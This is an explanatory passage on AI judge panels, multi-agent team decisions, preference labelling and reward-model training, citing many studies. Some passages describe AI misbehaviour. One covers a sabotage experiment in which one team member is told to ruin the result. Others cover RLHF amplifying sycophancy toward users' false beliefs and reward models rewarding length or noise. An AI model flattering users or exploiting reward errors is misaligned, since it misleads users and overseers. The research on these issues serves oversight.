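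The arrangement is more useful for saving money. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the cheap ones and usually weren't significantly more accurate.

### Does a weak judge drag down a panel?

Kohli removed each judge in turn from a panel of nine AI judges and recounted the votes. Six of the nine removals made the panel more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro helped most, adding 1.3 points, although Gemini ranked fifth of the nine in accuracy. Its errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, so it mostly added votes to their mistakes. Removing Llama 4 Scout, which was slightly less accurate than Gemini, lowered the panel's accuracy.

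Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to which judge to drop. But the evidence for dropping any particular judge is weak. Removing Gemini gave the best result of nine attempts, and the 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from 0.1 to 2.6 points.

Kohli also tested the panel on choosing the better of two answers to a prompt, the task closest to AI training. The panel was right on 92.7% of 1,000 pairs, and its best member was right on 95.5%. Kohli explains that an earlier paper by Verga and colleagues reported better results for panels because it compared them with the average judge.

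Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46 on the sentence-comparison task and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Choosing one judge from each developer didn't make their errors independent, since the two judges in each of the three most strongly correlated pairs came from different companies.

A panel can still help a developer decide which cases to send to people. On the same task, the nine judges were right 90.9% of the time when they all agreed and 63.1% when they didn't. People would give a more independent second opinion, since Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between four and six independent votes, compared with about two for the nine models. But the judges were unanimously wrong on about 29 of the 1,000 cases, and people would miss those errors if they reviewed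 only the disagreements.

### Teams of AI models that talk

Models can also discuss a problem before they vote. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put together teams of four models that differed in ability. The models gave their own answers, talked for four rounds and then voted. The teams solved problems instead of judging other models' work, but they show what happens when unequal models share a decision. Each row covers 100 problems:

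| Test | Vote without discussion | Team after discussion | Best member | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 73% | 76% | 78% | 88.8% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 44% | 51% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 14% | 28% | 29% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

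A plain vote scored below the best member on every test, by as much as 15 points, as the similar-competence condition predicts for an unequal group. Discussion recovered most of the loss on four of the five tests, leaving gaps of two points or less, which are too small to mean much with 100 problems. In mathematics, the team stayed more than ten points behind its best member.

Pappu and colleagues report larger losses, between 6.3% and 41.1%, but these figures compare the team with the oracle ceiling, which no single model reached either.

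The researchers then told each team which member had the most expertise on each problem. With this information, the teams beat their best member on four of the five tests, reaching 36% on Humanity's Last Exam and 75% in mathematics. No team could have this advantage in practice, because the researchers identified the expert from the correct answers. Even so, the teams fell between 2 and 12 points short of the ceiling, sometimes going with another member although they had been told who the expert was.

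Transcripts from a different set of tasks suggest why. In one task, a team of four models ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and only one model had NASA's reasoning about each item. The team's ranking error was 79% higher than that model's, and telling the others which model was the expert did not reduce it. In one exchange, the expert explained that a portable heater was unimportant because spacesuits control temperature. Another model called this a valid point and then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise.

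Teams made larger errors when members proposed more of these compromises and smaller errors when members deferred to the expert. Human pairs in the contrast task also gave the weaker partner's judgment too much weight. Teams of eight fell further behind their expert than teams of two or four. These tasks used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, so newer models may defer more readily.

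The same habit protected teams against sabotage. When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to ruin the result, the team's performance hardly changed. This matters for oversight because a developer may worry that one of its AI judges is unreliable or has been tampered with. But the sabotaged teams had no expert, so the experiment doesn't show how a team would treat an expert and a saboteur together.

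## Training a model on labels from strong and weak raters

Weak raters can be more useful for training a model than in a small vote on a single case, because the model learns patterns across thousands of ratings and no single label decides the result. But errors that raters share can do more damage in training, because the model learns those too.

### From labels to a trained model

Raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and this choice is called a preference label. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes two ways to use these labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the labels to train a reward model, which scores answers numerically, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they adjust the language model directly on the labels, without a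 reward model.

The usual reward model assumes that raters choose answer A over answer B with probability

1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If raters prefer one kind of answer 73% of the time, its score ends up about one point higher. Random mistakes bring that percentage closer to 50% and so shrink the gap, but they don't reverse it. If raters tend to pick the longer answer even when it is worse, length itself earns a higher score, and collecting more labels only confirms the mistake.

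### What a weak label is worth

If a right label counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, a rater with accuracy p has an average of d = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The total of n such labels averages nd. If p is close to one half and the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of about √n. Its reliability is its average divided by its standard deviation, which is about √n × d.

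Now add n labels from weaker raters, whose average is d₂, and count every label the same. The total averages n(d₁ + d₂) and its standard deviation is √(2n). The weak labels help only if

d₂/d₁ > √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41,

the same ratio as for pairs who follow the more confident partner. Raters who are right 60% of the time have a d of 0.20, so their weaker colleagues must be right more than 54.1% of the time. Labels from 55% raters help, and labels from 53% raters hurt.

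The limit also depends on how many weak labels there are:

| Weak labels per strong label | d₂/d₁ must exceed | Accuracy needed alongside 60% raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 54.9% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 54.1% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 53.3% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 52.5% |
| 24 | 0.17 | 51.7% |

The first few weak labels are the hardest to justify, just as the first few weak voters lowered a group's accuracy the most. Labels from the 53% raters hurt the model until they outnumber the strong raters' labels by about 4.4 to 1, and after that they help.

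Weighting each label in proportion to d removes the problem. Reliability then equals the square root of the sum of every label's d², so adding a label never lowers it. Near chance, d is half the log-odds weight, so this is a simpler form of the best voting rule. A 60% label adds 0.04 to the sum and a 55% label adds 0.01, so a developer on a fixed budget should be willing to pay up to four times as much for the 60% label. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) proves a result of the same form, in which the number of labels each task needs is inversely proportional to the crowd's collective reliability.

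Most useful raters do much better than chance, but the rule can still apply to them in training, because one pattern usually explains only a little of what makes an answer better. Suppose answers with a worked example are better than answers without one in 55% of comparisons. If raters' errors have nothing to do with examples, a rater who is right 90% of the time picks the answer with the example 54% of the time, and a rater who is right 60% of the time picks it 51% of the time. Both rates are close to chance, but one label from the 90% rater gives as much evidence about the pattern as 16 from the 60% rater. If weaker raters supply as many labels as the 90% raters and all labels count equally, adding the weaker raters' labels improves on using the 90% raters' labels alone only if the weaker raters are right more than about 67% of the time. In a vote of three, the threshold is 75%.

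Training also changes the best way to use a given number of labels. If three raters who are each right 70% of the time judge the same comparison, their majority is right 78.4% of the time, which produces one label with a d² of 0.32. If they judge three different comparisons instead, they produce three labels with a d² of 0.16 each. The total is 0.48, or about 50% more information about patterns. When new comparisons are easy to get, voting on each one before training wastes effort. Some overlap is still useful, because developers without an answer key need it to see how often raters agree.

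The rule fails when many raters label the same clear-cut comparison. Strong raters' labels then vary much less than weak raters', so unweighted weak labels do more harm than the ratio implies. As with log-odds weights, overrating a weak rater can still make the result worse. The rule also assumes that all mistakes do equal harm and are unrelated to the content of the answers, but neither assumption holds for real preference data.

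### Random errors in preference data

Swapping a random share q of the labels multiplies d by 1 − 2q, so swapping 25% should halve d. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested something close to this by training reward models on a public set of comparisons between AI answers, with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved with 16% of labels swapped for a model with 86 million parameters and with 33% swapped for one with 2 billion, on either side of the predicted 25%.

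The damage from swapped labels barely showed in the usual test of a reward model, which is how often it scores the preferred answer higher. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% swapped, it stayed above 61%.

Wu then checked whether the damage mattered in use. Each reward model chose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the reward model trained on unswapped labels scored the choices. The gain over picking an answer at random shrank as Wu swapped more labels, and vanished when half were swapped. But the corrupted reward models' own scores kept rising as they had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady progress. Even a reward model trained on pure noise tended to give longer answers higher scores.

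Where label errors fall matters as much as how many there are. When Wu swapped the 30% of labels on the closest comparisons, the smaller reward model reversed 40% of its preferences, nearly as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random. Swapping the 30% on the clearest comparisons reversed only 23%. Real errors probably fall mostly on close comparisons. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that error rates in public preference datasets range from slight to nearly 50%, and notes that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts.

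Wu's unswapped labels were also far from perfect. In that dataset, researchers agreed with the original raters on only 63% of comparisons. If both were equally accurate and erred independently, each was right about 75% of the time. The 50 people Wu hired online agreed with the existing labels even less often, 56.1% of the time. In 200 trials, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it and asked them to justify the choice. They failed to object in 91% of these trials. This suggests that they did not hold many of their first choices firmly, though it doesn't prove that those choices were wrong.

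*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similar tolerance of random errors. A reward model scored 84.3% on RewardBench, a public test, with the original labels and 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random. With entirely random labels it scored 53.2%, close to chance. A developer can therefore tolerate many careless raters, as long as their errors don't favour any particular kind of answer.

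### Choosing whom to ask

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview of the field, treats collecting labels as designing an experiment, in which the developer chooses which comparisons to label and who labels them. One approach is to collect labels from all the raters and work out afterwards whose to trust.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this without an answer key. The method estimates the true preference for each comparison, checks how often each rater matches those estimates, and then re-estimates the preferences, giving more weight to reliable raters. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. Comparisons on which reliable raters agree then count for more in training, so a five-to-nothing vote has more influence than a three-to-two vote. Huang and colleagues report better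 results than with standard methods, which treat the two votes alike. But like ranking doctors by agreement, the method can favour raters who make the same mistakes.

A method can also judge individual labels. In an example from *RE-PO* (2025), a prompt asked for only a single number between 1 and 14, but the preferred answer in the dataset began with the right number and continued with pages of unrelated problems and solutions. The method gave this label a confidence of about 0.04, so it had almost no weight. *Users as Annotators* (2025) goes further and drops every label from users who seem inattentive. By the d² rule, this discards some information, but it is safer than giving those users too much weight.

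Another approach is to choose which rater to ask before each question. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) simulated a system that recommends conference papers and can ask one of three professors which kind of paper is more relevant. Across 20 versions of the problem, with 25 runs each, the system earned more reward when it could choose its professor than when it got one at random. With random professors, it typically failed to find the best conference. The contrast was unusually sharp because one professor guessed and another was barely better than guessing, so two out of three random questions gave almost no information.

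A less accurate rater is sometimes more useful to ask than the most accurate one. Suppose a benchmark paper is known to have a value of 5, and the goal is to find out whether an applied paper has a value of 6 or 8. A nearly perfect rater prefers the applied paper every time, whether its value is 6 or 8. A noisier rater, who errs more often when two things are close in value, might prefer it 62% of the time if its value is 6 and 82% of the time if its value is 8. Asking the noisier rater repeatedly therefore shows how much better the applied paper is. The d² rule doesn't account for this because it treats a label only as evidence about which of two things is better.

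### Small models that train larger ones

Developers may one day have to train models that outperform every available rater. Researchers study this problem by having a small model label examples for a larger one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, did so with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
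| Larger model before training | 75.1% |
| Small model that supplied the labels | 79.2% |
| Larger model trained on those labels | 82.5% |
| Larger model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The small models started out more accurate because they had already trained on each task. The larger models still finished 3.3 points ahead, which shows that a model can learn from labels without copying all the errors in them.

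The small models also supplied knowledge that the larger ones lacked. Goel and colleagues looked at test questions that a small model got right but the larger model got wrong even after training on correct labels. When trained on the small model's labels instead, the larger model answered 42.2% of these questions correctly.

Gains were bigger when the two models made different errors. The correlation between the similarity of their errors and the gain from training was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 once Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy. Error overlap therefore matters in its own right, but much less than one would infer from the first correlation.

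*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) explains mathematically why a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. A model inherits only the errors that fit patterns it can represent. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the model trained by one set has a squared error of 3 and the model trained by the other has a squared error of 6.

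Li and Cai also show that adding a supervisor helps when ρ < σ₁/σ₂, a condition with the same form as the earlier one for weighted averages. Here σ₁ is the typical error that the trained model inherits from the best mix of existing supervisors, σ₂ is the error it would inherit from the new one, and ρ is the correlation between the two. A weak supervisor can therefore help if the errors the model inherits from it are different enough. Li and Cai prove that a developer can't generally check this with unlabelled examples alone, though a modest number of verified answers can be enough. Their theory covers only learners that respond linearly to labels, and they tested it only on artificial data.

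Some weak labels are also much better than others. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with 125 million parameters labelled comparisons for one with 1.3 billion. On the paper's main measure, the larger model scored 65.7% after training on human labels, 66.7% after training on all of the small model's labels, and 70.0% after training on only the 30% of those labels that the small model was most confident about. Leaving out the close comparisons, where errors do most harm, would explain this gain.

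Training on weak labels can also fail. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues found that the larger model often became less accurate than its supervisors when the test examples differed from the training examples. Learning to weight several weak supervisors helped, with the more accurate ones getting more weight. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to learn any mathematical reasoning from weaker models. In that paper's theoretical model, the trained model keeps part of its supervisors' bias however many labels they supply.

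### Can human errors offset an AI judge's?

Training a model on a strong AI judge's scores pushes it towards whatever the judge scores highly, including answers that score well only because the judge makes a consistent mistake. This is the argument for keeping weaker human raters as well. If people make different mistakes, adding their labels should lower the scores of those answers, even if people are wrong more often than the judge.

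Training can turn a slight preference into a strong one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Standard training multiplies the odds that the model gives one answer rather than another by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in their scores and β is the strength of optimisation. If raters prefer agreement to correction 55% of the time, the gap is 0.2. A model that initially agrees half the time will then agree 55% of the time at a β of 1, 88% at 10 and 98% at 20.

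Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they kept only the highest-scoring of several answers from a language model, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

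This result supports the worry about optimising against consistent errors, but it also raises the main objection to using human labels as a cure, which is that sycophancy probably comes in part from people. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that human raters systematically reward sycophantic answers, while AI judges have a bias towards long answers that differs from people's. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people's inconsistent judgments of harmful content leaned towards permissiveness instead of scattering evenly.

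Whether human labels help depends on the size of each bias relative to the signal. In this invented example, a bias is measured on the same scale as d, so 0.12 means picking the longer or more flattering of two equally good answers 56% of the time:

| | AI judge | People | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal about quality (d) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Bias towards length | 0.12 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Bias towards flattery | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.075 |
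| Length bias divided by signal | 0.20 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Flattery bias divided by signal | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

Adding people's labels cuts the relative bias towards length by a third but more than triples the relative bias towards flattery. In general, extra raters reduce a relative bias only if their own ratio of bias to signal is smaller than the judge's. Weak raters have little signal, so even a modest bias in their labels can increase the relative bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a related danger, that correcting a reward model for one bias can redirect training towards the others.

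Methods that allow for random labelling mistakes don't solve the problem of systematic ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random label swaps with swaps that favoured shorter answers. When at least 20% of the labels were swapped to favour shorter answers, a method designed to correct for noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO.

The evidence that people and AI judges make different errors is stronger than the evidence that mixing their labels improves a trained model. Shi and colleagues found that a model's errors overlapped less with people's errors than with another model's. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. A second AI judge may therefore become a weaker check as models improve, which would make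 an independent source of labels more valuable. But these findings don't show that a less accurate human rater is the right source.

### Mixing human and AI labels

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the mixture directly. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to give helpful answers and to summarise posts, using human preference data, AI-generated data or both. They estimated that a human example costs $1.30, while an AI-generated one cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summarisation. They used another AI model to judge how often each trained model's answer beat a reference answer.

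Human labels cost about 130 times as much as the AI judge's, so the d² rule favours them only if their d is more than √130, or 11.4, times the AI judge's. Even if human labels were always correct, they would be worth the price only if the AI judge were right less than 54.4% of the time. Consistent with this, human data never outperformed AI data at equal cost, at any budget from $100 to $1,000.

Adding more AI-generated labels did not keep helping, although the rule also predicts that it should. Most of the benefit came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. On helpfulness, one model's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget. Consistent errors or a lack of variety, unlike random errors, would explain why the gains levelled off. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat their best results from AI-generated data on helpfulness, but none did on summarisation.

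Banerjee and colleagues then spent $13,000 on mixtures, and 95% to 99% of the money went to human data. AI-generated examples were so cheap that they still outnumbered the human ones in most helpfulness mixtures. On average, no mixture clearly beat the better of the two sources, and several were worse than both. One model's summaries won 72% of comparisons when the model was trained on AI-generated data, 59% when it was trained on human data, and 52% to 56% when it was trained on a mixture.

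This result is evidence against simply combining the two datasets, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adding human labels to an AI judge's. The datasets contained different prompts and answers, and the first stage of training taught the models to imitate the preferred answers, so a mixture also combined two writing styles. The researchers compared the mixtures with the best AI-only result from several budgets, which favours the AI-only data. The AI that scored the results may also share biases with the AI that labelled the training data. Its choices matched those of two researchers on 66% to 78% of a sample of comparisons, about as often as the two researchers agreed with each other, but that check could easily miss a shared bias. A better test would have people and an AI judge label the same comparisons, train models on each set of labels and on both, and have independent experts assess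 the results.

Models trained on human preferences inferred from Reddit votes did worse than untrained ones, while models trained on comparisons by people given written guidelines improved steadily as the budget grew. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that popular comments may be funny or well timed rather than helpful.

It may be more useful to have people correct an AI judge's labels than to pool their labels with its. In *ACT as Human* (2025), an AI labels the data and then reviews its own labels, and people check the ones it finds suspicious. If the AI mislabelled 20% of examples and could identify its errors perfectly, people would need to check only that 20%. In practice, it missed some errors, and models trained on the resulting labels did slightly worse on all six datasets. Having people check another 10% nearly removed the loss on four datasets and reduced it on the other two. *HyPAC*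 (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly sends each example to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a person, depending on uncertainty. This cut labelling costs by 78.5% while keeping the error rate within a set limit.

Like other methods that route by confidence, both miss errors that the AI makes with high confidence. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a way to use human labels even where the AI judge is confident. For each new comparison, the system finds similar ones that people have already labelled and gives them to a group of AI judges as examples before the judges vote. A few human labels can then influence many AI labels without being outvoted by them, but any bias in the human examples would spread in the same way.
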